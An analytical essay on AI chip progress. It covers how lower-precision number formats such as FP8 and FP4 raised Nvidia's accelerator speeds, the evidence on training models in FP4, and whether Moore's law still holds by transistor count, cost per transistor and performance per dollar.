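Tensor cores raised the work per transistor about fourfold between the P100 and the V100. It roughly doubled with the H100, which had larger tensor cores and a clock rate about 1.3 times as high. The other two steps brought no gain. The V100 was already on sale when Fuchs and Wentzlaff published. From the V100 to Rubin, the number of transistors grew 16-fold, but the work per transistor only doubled.

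Nvidia got much larger gains by using fewer bits for each number. In FP4, Rubin performs about 104,000 operations per second per transistor, nearly nine times as many as in FP16. Bitcoin miners can't use this method because a single wrong bit makes their result useless, whereas a neural network can often give good answers with rounded weights. Fuchs and Wentzlaff counted lower precision as a form of specialisation, but they underestimated how far AI developers could reduce it.

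For a fixed calculation, the accelerator wall describes Nvidia's recent chips fairly well. Dally has been right that peak performance would keep rising, but some of the ways to raise it are nearly exhausted. Instruction overhead is already small, and a four-bit format has few bits left to remove.

Physical limits allow larger gains than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates the minimum energy needed for switching, wiring and leakage, and puts the limit at about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. Reaching it would mean between seven and eight doublings, and would take better transistors and wiring as well as better designs.

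## Lower-precision numbers as a source of speed

An accelerator's peak speed depends heavily on how many bits it uses for each number. Dally attributes the largest factor in Nvidia's thousandfold gain, 16, to shorter number formats.

### How a floating-point number uses its bits

One bit of a floating-point number gives its sign. A few more give the exponent, which sets its size, and the rest give the fraction, which sets its precision. *FP4Quant* (2026) uses the standard formula, which amounts to

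value = ± 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction),

where the bias is a constant that makes negative powers possible. The usual FP4 format has two exponent bits, one fraction bit and a bias of 1. An exponent of 3 and a fraction of ½ give 2² × 1.5 = 6, the largest value. The lowest exponent follows a slightly different rule to make room for zero. FP4 can therefore represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

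To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies their fractions and adds their exponents. As in long multiplication, it multiplies every digit of one fraction by every digit of the other. A fraction of m bits has m + 1 digits, counting the 1 in front of it, so the circuit forms (m + 1)² one-bit products and adds them up. Adding the exponents takes much less circuitry, so the multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length.

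| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 64 |
| FP8 (precise version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

By this rule, about seven FP8 multipliers fit in the area of one FP16 multiplier. Chips usually gain less because they add up the products in a longer format, often FP32, whatever the format of the inputs, and because halving the bits per number only doubles how many numbers the same wires can deliver.

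### From FP32 to FP8

Developers once trained most neural networks in FP32. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from limited data that FP16 on tensor cores was roughly ten times as fast. But FP16 has a narrow range. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change it. Gradients far below FP16's smallest positive number, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, turn into zero. Developers avoided this by scaling the gradients up before storing them and back down afterwards. BF16 rarely needs this correction because it has as many exponent bits as FP32, but it is less precise than FP16, with three fewer fraction bits.

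Short formats only partly replace FP32. In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. Developers therefore usually keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and use the short format for matrix multiplications. Most "FP4 training" also works this way.

FP8 came next. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with helping to show that FP8 was good enough for leading models. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reports that FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models after about three years. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it will become the standard around 2028. But Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and many leading developers no longer publish it.

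### Block scaling

FP4's few values can't cover the range of numbers in a neural network, so block scaling stores a scale factor for each small group of neighbouring values. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, compares two versions. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16, stores each group's scale factor in FP8, and adds another for the whole matrix.

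Suppose a group contains 0.02, −0.09, 0.31 and 1.2. To map the largest value to 6, the top of FP4's range, the chip uses a scale factor of 1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2. It divides each value by 0.2 and rounds the result to the nearest FP4 number. Multiplying the rounded number by 0.2 gives approximately the original value. In MXFP4, the scale factor would have to be a power of two, here 0.25.

| Original | Divided by 0.2 | Stored in FP4 | Recovered, scale 0.2 | Recovered, scale 0.25 |
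|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.09 | −0.45 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.125 |
| 0.31 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

(The example ignores the small error from storing 0.2 in FP8.) If the last value were 12, the scale factor would be 2 and the other three values would all round to zero. In smaller groups, such an outlier affects fewer values, but more scale factors are needed. With an 8-bit scale factor per group, each value takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits in NVFP4 and 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits in MXFP4. The multipliers still handle only four-bit numbers, because the chip adds up the products within a group before it applies the scale factors.

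### Rubin's speed by format

Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 2,520 petaFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second) for FP4 training, 1,260 in FP8 and 288 in FP16. That is 35, 17.5 and 4 per GPU. Nvidia also gives a figure of 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU for running models in FP4, but this assumes sparsity.

Nvidia's specifications for the Blackwell-based GB200 give the combined speed of two GPUs, and the FP8 and FP16 figures include a doubling from sparsity. Dividing those figures by four gives 5 petaFLOP/s per GPU in FP8 and 2.5 in FP16, which matches the speeds SemiAnalysis lists. Nvidia later raised only the FP4 speed in an improved version, Blackwell Ultra.

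| Format, without sparsity | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin relative to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| FP8 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| FP4 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 3.5 |

The FP16 gain matches the 1.62-fold growth in transistors. The gains in FP8 and FP4 are more than twice as large, so Nvidia probably devoted much of the new circuitry to short formats. FP8 was twice as fast as FP16 on Blackwell and is 4.4 times as fast on Rubin, still less than the sevenfold difference in multiplier area. AMD's MI455X is similar, with 5 petaFLOP/s in FP16, 20.1 in FP8 and 40.3 in FP4.

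Rubin's FP4 speed is 35 times the H100's FP16 speed, a gain made over four years. If both chips use FP16, the gain is only fourfold, or two doublings, one of which came from the second die. The change of format accounts for the other factor of 8.75, or about three of the five doublings. In FP8, which the H100 already supported, Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H100, so even growth at fixed precision depends on which format is used.

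Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured a longer trend for Epoch AI and found that FP16 speed had grown by 36 percent a year. FP32 speed had grown at a similar rate, and tensor cores and new formats had added further gains. Epoch AI's published chip list ends in 2025, but Nvidia's chips allow a rough update. FP16 speed on tensor cores grew 32-fold from the V100 in 2017 to Rubin in 2026, doubling every 1.8 years. Speed per die grew 16-fold, doubling every 2.3 years. This comparison covers only two chips from one company, but it shows no sign that growth in a fixed format has slowed.

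### Can models train in FP4?

Researchers test a format by training the same model in FP4 and in BF16 or FP8, then comparing the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Nvidia's 2025 report found that training diverged if every linear layer (the matrix multiplications that hold most of the weights) used FP4. Its method kept about 15 percent of these layers in BF16 and added three techniques:

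- **Stochastic rounding.** A gradient of 0.1 lies between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding always gives 0, but rounding up with a probability of 20 percent gives 0.1 on average.
- **Hadamard transforms.** These replace a group of values with sums and differences, which spreads out outliers. The group (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Transforming both inputs to a multiplication leaves the exact result unchanged.
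- **Square blocks.** Training uses each weight matrix once by rows and once by columns. A scale factor shared by a 16 × 16 square gives the same rounded weights both times.

With this method, the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 loss for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent above it. The model scored close to the FP8 version on most tests, including 62.58 percent against 62.62 percent on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but averaged about three points lower on coding.

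Nvidia has since used FP4 for a far larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia measured the gap between FP4 and BF16 by switching copies of the partly trained model to BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The gap averaged less than 0.4 percent, but a model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have done better. One copy ended with a gap of 0.03 percent, but by then the loss was diverging in both formats.

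Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined Nvidia's method with newer ones and compared the results with full BF16 runs. An 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers used FP4. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model of the same size stayed stable with all its eligible internal layers in FP4, but that run ended at 189 billion tokens, short of the point where the other model diverged. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can favour the wrong method.

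Smaller experiments have used FP4 for more of the training or tried other methods. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends the format to the optimiser, which updates the weights, and to attention, which relates tokens to each other. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the gap for one model ranged from 0.87 to 6.5 percent, depending on the method.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above BF16 |
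|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% (BF16 copies) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% (against FP8) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% (best method) |
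| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2 billion | 0.2% |

None of these runs shows low-precision training fully matching higher-precision training. Wang and colleagues at AMD, who simulated MXFP4 on chips without FP4 circuits, reported the smallest gap from a full BF16 run. Their model needed 5 percent more steps to reach a target loss. They checked the loss only every 768 steps, so this difference of one interval was the smallest they could detect.

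The gap in loss between 4-bit and BF16 training is easier to judge by the extra training needed to close it. In Nvidia's 2025 tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 1.5 percent above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent above it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.2 percent would take about 45 percent more training, and closing a gap of 0.4 percent about 13 percent more. This conversion is rough, because further reductions in loss take more training as a model improves.

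FP4 is worthwhile if it saves more time than this, but the saving can be far smaller than peak speeds suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that FP4 made training about 20 percent faster than BF16, although Blackwell's peak speed is at least four times as high in FP4. A fourfold speedup of the multiplications done in FP4 would produce that gain if they had taken up only 22 percent of the original training time. Converting numbers to FP4 also takes time. Larger models should gain more, since they usually spend a larger share of their time on large matrix multiplications. Developers can also recover much of the lost accuracy by finishing training in a higher-precision format, which Dory used for the last quarter of its 6 trillion training tokens.

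### Scaling laws for precision

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E.

Researchers fit the constants to many small runs. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposed that low precision acts like a reduction in N, so a larger model can make up for it. It suggested that training larger models in lower precision may be the best use of a given amount of computing. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that beyond some amount of data, further low-precision training made a model worse. Larger models and smaller blocks raised that amount.

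In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) add an error term that neither more parameters nor more data removes. They illustrate it with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25 but which the chip rounds to a whole number. The best rounded value is 0, with a squared error of 1/16. However, training pushes the unrounded master weight up when the rounded value is 0 and down when it is 1. The rounded weight therefore repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 indefinitely, and its average squared error stays at 3/16.

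On 375 runs, their law predicted the loss of larger models and longer runs better than an earlier law without this error. It also implies that the best precision rises with the computing budget. If FP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and FP4 is three times as fast, the law implies that training should move to FP8 throughout at about 5 × 10²² operations. But the largest models in the fit had 0.9 billion parameters and were trained on up to 36 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming six per parameter per token. The predicted switch would therefore require about 250 times as many operations as the longest of those runs.

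Nemotron 3 Ultra used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, well past that point, and its gap was smaller than that of Nvidia's smaller models. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which tested models of up to 124 billion parameters, also found that the gap shrank with more computation but did not disappear. Both results are compatible with a small permanent error. They make it less likely that FP4 becomes useless at large scale, but only a comparison with an FP8 run using the same amount of computation could show which format is better.

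### Below four bits

Going from 16 bits to four took two halvings. Two more would leave a single bit, which could hold only a sign, so shorter formats can't provide another gain of the same size. Intermediate lengths may not help either, since Nvidia and AMD both list the same speed for six-bit numbers as for eight-bit ones. A two-bit format could perhaps double the speed once more, but FP4 multipliers are already tiny, and a two-bit format would still need long sums and scale factors.

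There is also little evidence that large models can train this way. Ternary models, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1, need about 1.58 bits per weight. *TernaryLM* (2026) trained one with 132 million parameters on simple synthetic stories. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites ternary models of up to 3.9 billion parameters, and a study of one- to four-bit models of up to 8 billion. In that study, models performed better when they were trained at full precision for about 90 percent of training and then switched to few bits. The finished model needs fewer resources to run, but this approach saves little during training.

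Shorter number formats can therefore double peak speed at most once more, and even that is uncertain. They can keep speeding up actual training for longer, because many developers have yet to adopt FP4 and those who have may get only a small part of its peak speed.

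## Whether the doubling still holds

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on the measure. The number of transistors in the largest processors still doubles about every two years. The number on each die now takes almost twice as long to double, and the cost of each transistor, Moore's original concern, may have stopped falling. Shorter number formats make a chip faster without adding transistors, so they don't count towards the law.

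### Transistors per product

Intel's 4004 of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Rubin of 2026 has 336 billion. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(336 billion ÷ 2,300) = log₂(146 million) = 27.1.

That is one doubling every 2.03 years over 55 years. Doubling exactly every two years would have produced 437 billion transistors by 2026, so Rubin is about nine months behind that pace.

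An average over 55 years can hide a recent slowdown. Counting one of Rubin's two dies instead of both halves the final transistor count but raises the average doubling time only to 2.11 years. Much of the growth came from using more silicon. The 4004 measured 12 square millimetres, while each Rubin die measures about 800, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Rubin's two dies together have about 133 times the area of the 4004, which accounts for 7.1 doublings. The other 20 doublings came from higher density, at a rate of one every 2.7 years, which is close to the three years Moore gave in 2003.

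A trend fitted to many chips depends less on the choice of endpoints. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated statistical analysis, fitted a line to Wikipedia's list of processors since 1970 and found a doubling every 2.12 years. The estimate was 2.08 years up to 2009 and 2.44 afterwards, but the later figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.96 to 3.24, so the difference may be due to chance. The list also mixes phone chips, GPUs and multi-die packages, which makes a change in manufacturing hard to detect.

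Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at MIT used a database of processors to compare the average number of transistors in CPUs for each year from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". This is compatible with Rubin being near the long-run trend, because the average CPU can fall behind while a few very expensive AI processors keep up.

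### Transistors per die

Nvidia's recent processors show the effect of adding a second die. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, the calculation is

- per package: log₂(336 ÷ 80) = 2.07 doublings in four years, or one every 1.9 years
- per die: log₂(168 ÷ 80) = 1.07 doublings in four years, or one every 3.7 years.

These figures round the dates to whole years. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and Rubin on 5 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). Using those dates shortens the doubling times to 1.8 and 3.5 years.

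The choice of chips matters more, because the count per die rises in steps with each new node. A longer comparison evens these out:

| Period | Doubling time per package | Doubling time per die |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) to H100 (2022) | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| H100 (2022) to Rubin (2026) | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
| P100 (2016) to Rubin (2026) | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |

Growth per package sped up just as growth per die slowed down. The doubling time also depends on whether a board with two GPUs counts as one product or two. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that older boards such as the K80 already carried two dies, connected by a relatively slow switch. The K80 had 14.2 billion transistors in 2014. The doubling time from the K80 to Rubin is 2.6 years if the whole board counts as one product and 2.2 years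 if each of its GPUs counts separately.

Nvidia's dies are already close to the reticle limit, so the number of transistors per die can grow only as fast as density. TSMC promises density gains of 1.15 times for N2 and a further 1.2 times for A14, which would raise Rubin's 168 billion transistors per die to about 232 billion. A package would need 1.34 trillion transistors by 2030, or about six of those dies, to keep up with a doubling every two years.

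### The 48-fold package

TSMC forecasts 48 times as many compute transistors per package by 2029, and this growth relies even more heavily on extra silicon. The table splits the growth into doublings, starting either from N7, as TSMC does, or from the N5 family, which is more realistic.

| Source of growth | Starting from N7 | Starting from N5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher density | 4 times (2.0 doublings) | 2.2 times (1.2 doublings) |
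| More dies | 12 times (3.6 doublings) | 12 times (3.6 doublings) |
| Both | 48 times (5.6 doublings) | 27 times (4.7 doublings) |
| Share of doublings from more dies | 64% | 76% |

N7 entered production in 2018 and A14 is due in 2028, so the fourfold gain in density between them will have taken about ten years, or about five years per doubling.

If the price rises tenfold, as Tom's Hardware expects, a 27-fold increase in transistors would give 2.7 times as many per dollar, a doubling every three and a half years. If the lower dies hold only cache, compute transistors per dollar would rise by only about a third over the whole period. The price is a rough guess and includes memory, but it shows how much slower the growth is when the price of the extra dies is counted.

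### A processor the size of a wafer

Cerebras makes each of its processors from most of a wafer. Its WSE-3, released in 2024, has 4 trillion transistors. The number of transistors per processor doubled 30.7 times in the 53 years from the 4004 to the WSE-3, or once every 1.7 years, so by this measure the industry has outpaced Moore's law.

The lithography machine prints the wafer as 84 separate fields, as usual. The manufacturer then adds wires across the narrow strips between fields, where it would normally cut. The finished processor covers 46,225 square millimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it would have about 46 defects on average, and the chance of having none would be practically zero. Cerebras therefore divides the processor into some 900,000 small cores, adds spares and routes data around the faulty ones. Each core covers about 0.05 square millimetres, so 46 defects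 would disable only a few dozen of them.

An ordinary wafer has room for about 63 dies the size of the H100, which together contain 5 trillion transistors. The WSE-3 has so many transistors mainly because Cerebras does not cut the wafer into separate dies. Its circuits are less dense than the H100's, with 87 million transistors per square millimetre compared with 98 million.

Counting transistors per die doesn't solve the problem, because Cerebras's WSE-3 is a single piece of silicon. Keeping the wafer whole gave Cerebras a very large one-time increase in transistor count, but a processor that already fills the wafer can gain more transistors only through higher density. The WSE-2 had 2.6 trillion transistors in 2020, and the WSE-3 had 1.5 times as many four years later, a doubling time of more than six years.

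### The cost of a transistor

If yield stays the same, the cost of a transistor changes with the price of a wafer and the number of transistors on it:

change in cost per transistor = change in wafer price ÷ change in density.

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, but most reports put an N2 wafer at about $30,000. N2 fits 15 percent more transistors on a wafer than N3, so it lowers the cost per transistor only if an N3 wafer costs more than about $26,100 ($30,000 ÷ 1.15).

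Reported N3 prices are on both sides of that threshold. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) reports one figure of around $20,000 and another of $25,000 to $27,000, which it attributes to supply-chain sources. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000 to $20,000.

The next price increase may be larger. TechNode (2025) reports that a "1.4nm" wafer could cost up to $45,000, while HWCooling gives the same price for A16, the 1.6-nanometre node. Both cite Taiwanese newspapers from the same publishing group, so both figures may come from one report. The table covers both cases.

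| Change of node | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 at $20,000 to N2 | up 50% | up 15% | up 30% |
| N3 at $25,000 to N2 | up 20% | up 15% | up 4% |
| N3 at $27,000 to N2 | up 11% | up 15% | down 3% |
| N2 to A16 at $45,000 | up 50% | up 7–10% | up 36–40% |
| N2 to A14 at $45,000 | up 50% | up 20% | up 25% |

Even on the most favourable figures, N2 reduces the cost per transistor by only 3 percent. In *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, James says that this cost fell by 20 to 30 percent a year during the industry's first era. An A14 wafer would have to cost less than $36,000 for its transistors to be cheaper than N2's.

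Older nodes used to become cheaper as well, but TrendForce reports that TSMC planned to raise the prices of its 3- to 7-nanometre nodes by single-digit percentages in 2026. The density of those nodes is fixed, so any price rise directly raises the cost per transistor.

### Did the cost stop falling at 28 nanometres?

Some engineers think the cost per transistor stopped falling more than a decade before N2. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, made that claim about the 28-nanometre node in 2014. Milind Shah of Google repeated it at an engineering conference in 2023, reporting that the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next. Or-Bach's company develops 3D chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he benefits if people believe this, but Google buys large numbers of chips and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. Shah's figures showed transistors costing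 slightly more at 5 and 3 nanometres than at 28, according to PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*.

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* also finds that the cost levelled off around 2012. Its graph comes from a 2019 presentation by Qualcomm's chief executive and ends in 2016, so it does not cover the 7, 5 or 3 nanometre processes.

Intel disagreed at the time. In the talk *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), the head of Intel's manufacturing group, accepted that the cost of each square millimetre of silicon was rising at an increasing rate. But Intel had raised density by more than usual, which Holt said had kept the cost per transistor on its historical path. The price per transistor had fallen 60,000-fold between Intel's 4004 and one of its 14-nanometre processors, halving about every 2.8 years. Outsiders could not check the claim about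 recent transistor costs, because Intel kept its wafer costs secret.

Greg Yeric of the chip designer Arm questioned the evidence for rising costs, arguing that all the graphs came from a single report by the consultancy IBS, which had modelled the costs (McLellan, 2016, *Moore's Law at 50*). He also showed that whether costs rose depended on how many chips a company made. If designing a chip and making its masks costs $300 million, that adds $3 to each chip when the company makes 100 million, but $1,000 when it makes 300,000. The cost per transistor could therefore keep falling for phone chips and stop falling for specialised ones.

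Live in the Future has since compiled estimates for ten nodes, using published densities and reported wafer prices. Some of the prices come from IBS, so this is not a fully independent check. Six of the nodes show the trend:

| Node | Year | Price per wafer | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | $11.30 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | $2.77 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | $1.55 |
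| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | $1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 | $1.18 |

On these estimates, the cost fell by about 18 percent a year before 28 nanometres and 9 percent a year from 28 to 3 nanometres. It then rose by 22 percent at 2 nanometres. This rise is smaller than the 30 percent calculated above because the published densities imply a larger density gain for N2 than TSMC claims for a mixed chip.

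Part of the disagreement comes from using the density of the most tightly packed logic to represent the whole chip. Memory cells did not shrink from N5 to N3E, so if the wafer price rose from $16,000 to $20,000 between those nodes, the cost per transistor fell by 22 percent for pure logic but rose by about 2 percent for a chip that was half memory.

Comparing actual products avoids the problem of ideal densities. Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, 2.1 times as many as the H100. If Nvidia paid $16,000 per wafer for the H100 and between $20,000 and $27,000 for Rubin, the silicon cost of a transistor fell by 21 to 42 percent in four years. This estimate leaves out packaging and defects, and Nvidia's real prices are unknown. Still, the evidence fits a slower decline in transistor cost after 28 nanometres better than a complete stop, at least for chips made in large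 numbers.

### The argument that the law is dead

Dan Hutcheson, the analyst who had kept a tally of failed predictions of the law's end, predicted its end himself in October 2025. Hutcheson (2025) argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that wafer cost per unit of area is now rising faster than transistor density.

The argument that Moore's law has ended rests on defining the law as a fall in the cost of each transistor. Each new node now makes chips only slightly denser and raises the price of a wafer by more, so shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper. Packaging doesn't make them cheaper either, because a package can hold more transistors only by using more silicon, at the same high price.

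The number of transistors per package is still doubling, but this does not answer an argument about cost. Some reply that Moore's law concerns the number of transistors, but Moore himself used both number and cost as measures. In 2015, as Holt quotes him, he said his message had been that integrated circuits were "the road to less-expensive electronics".

The claim about density is hard to dispute because it rests on TSMC's own figures. The claim about wafer prices is weaker because it depends on unofficial reports. N2 may also have left the cost per transistor almost unchanged. Wafer prices include TSMC's profit, so they can rise faster than manufacturing costs. Yeric had warned that people predicting the law's end often gave too much weight to early data and underestimated how far costs would fall as production grew.

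Packaging can lower the cost of a processor. AMD saved 41 percent by using four dies, but that saving came from better yield, and a company cannot repeat it at every generation. Stanford University notes that placing dies side by side raises the cost per transistor because the manufacturer also has to make the layer that connects them, though chiplets can still reduce the overall cost. The argument is therefore strong for the nodes after N2 if wafers reach $45,000, but N2 alone does not settle it.

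Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had declared Moore's law dead by 2017, and Patterson (2017), in *Nvidia CEO Says Moore's Law Is Dead*, calls him the first head of a major chip company to do so. In 2022, when customers were complaining about the price of Nvidia's graphics cards, Huang said that getting twice the performance at the same cost was "completely over", according to Windows Central's *Quote of the day by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. In his March 2026 keynote, he said the law had "run out of steam" and presented accelerated computing as the alternative (transcript in NVIDIA, 2026).

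TechSpot reported that Huang has also claimed Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Moore's law. The two claims are compatible if better transistors alone no longer bring large gains and Nvidia gets the rest of its gains from design, number formats and extra silicon. But Huang's company sells the alternative he recommends, and he is talking about performance at a given price rather than the cost of a transistor.

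Intel's leaders had the opposite interest, because the company's business depended on its lead in manufacturing. Holt saw "no reason to predict an early end" as long as new nodes lowered costs. In 2022, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, contradicted Huang within days, according to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink*. By the end of 2023, however, Gelsinger said the doubling time was closer to three years.

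TSMC's Kevin Zhang said in 2024 that he did not care whether Moore's law was alive, as long as TSMC could keep improving its technology. The company's 48-fold forecast reflects the same attitude, since it combines gains from density and extra dies in a single figure.

Hutcheson proposes a new Moore's law in which scaling and new materials increase the value of chips instead of lowering their cost. AI companies pay large sums for processors, which supports the idea that value has risen. But this version has no agreed unit or doubling time, so nobody could show that it had failed.

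### More money and more researchers

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. By 2015 a large factory cost about $14 billion, so at that rate one would have cost $47 billion in 2022. That year TSMC planned to spend $40 billion on two factories in Arizona. Factory costs have therefore risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts, though factories differ in size and in what they make.

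SemiAnalysis puts the planned capacity of the Arizona site at 50,000 wafers a month. The investment comes to about $13,300 per wafer over five years of full production, excluding materials, power and wages.

Higher factory costs mattered less when density was doubling every two years. If the cost of a factory doubled over four years, the new factory could produce four times as many transistors, which halved the investment per transistor. If density rises only 20 percent in three years, the same increase in factory costs would raise the investment per transistor by more than half over four years.

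The number of researchers has grown as well. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated the research needed to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. They divided the research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an approximate number of researchers. That number was about 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. Because the rate of doubling had stayed the same, each researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much to it.

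The estimate is uncertain because the companies' research budgets also paid for work largely unrelated to transistor counts. It also assumes a constant doubling every two years, but transistor counts on Nvidia's dies have recently doubled only every 3.7 years. At that pace, each researcher's contribution would have nearly halved again, even if the number of researchers had not grown since 2014.

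## Computation per dollar and per watt

Buyers can compare AI processors by two ratios. Performance per dollar is peak speed divided by purchase price. Operations per joule is speed divided by power, since a watt is one joule per second. Adding a second die doubles the transistors, but neither ratio changes if speed, price and power all double too. A shorter number format can raise both ratios without adding transistors.

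### What a dollar buys

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it adds up all the chips sold and calculates

performance per dollar = total performance of the chips ÷ total spending on them.

Popular chips count for more than rare ones. Spending is in constant 2025 dollars, and performance is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Both come to about 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations per second, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of its numbers does not raise its measured performance.

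Performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the 49 percent figure in November 2026. However, the average rose from 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter to 1.4 trillion in the last, which is about 40 percent a year. The trend fitted to all 12 quarters is steeper because the average rose fastest in the middle of the period and changed little at either end.

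Growth came in spurts because buyers moved from one generation of chips to the next. The table, calculated from the study's quarterly figures, shows the change.

| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share on Blackwell | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q4 2023 | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |
| Q2 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
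| Q1 2025 | 21% | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q4 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.33 |

Until mid-2024 most of the money went to the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, and average performance per dollar improved by only 6 percent a year. The H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls, held the average back slightly. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which had delivered 23 percent more than those bought in 2023.

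Nvidia completed only one full change of generation in the three years, so the growth rate depends on when the period starts and ends. The confidence interval doesn't capture this because Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the same 12 quarters.

A longer comparison also shows growth of 49 percent a year. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300, the Blackwell Ultra version sold with a CPU, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. It has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar, after nine years.

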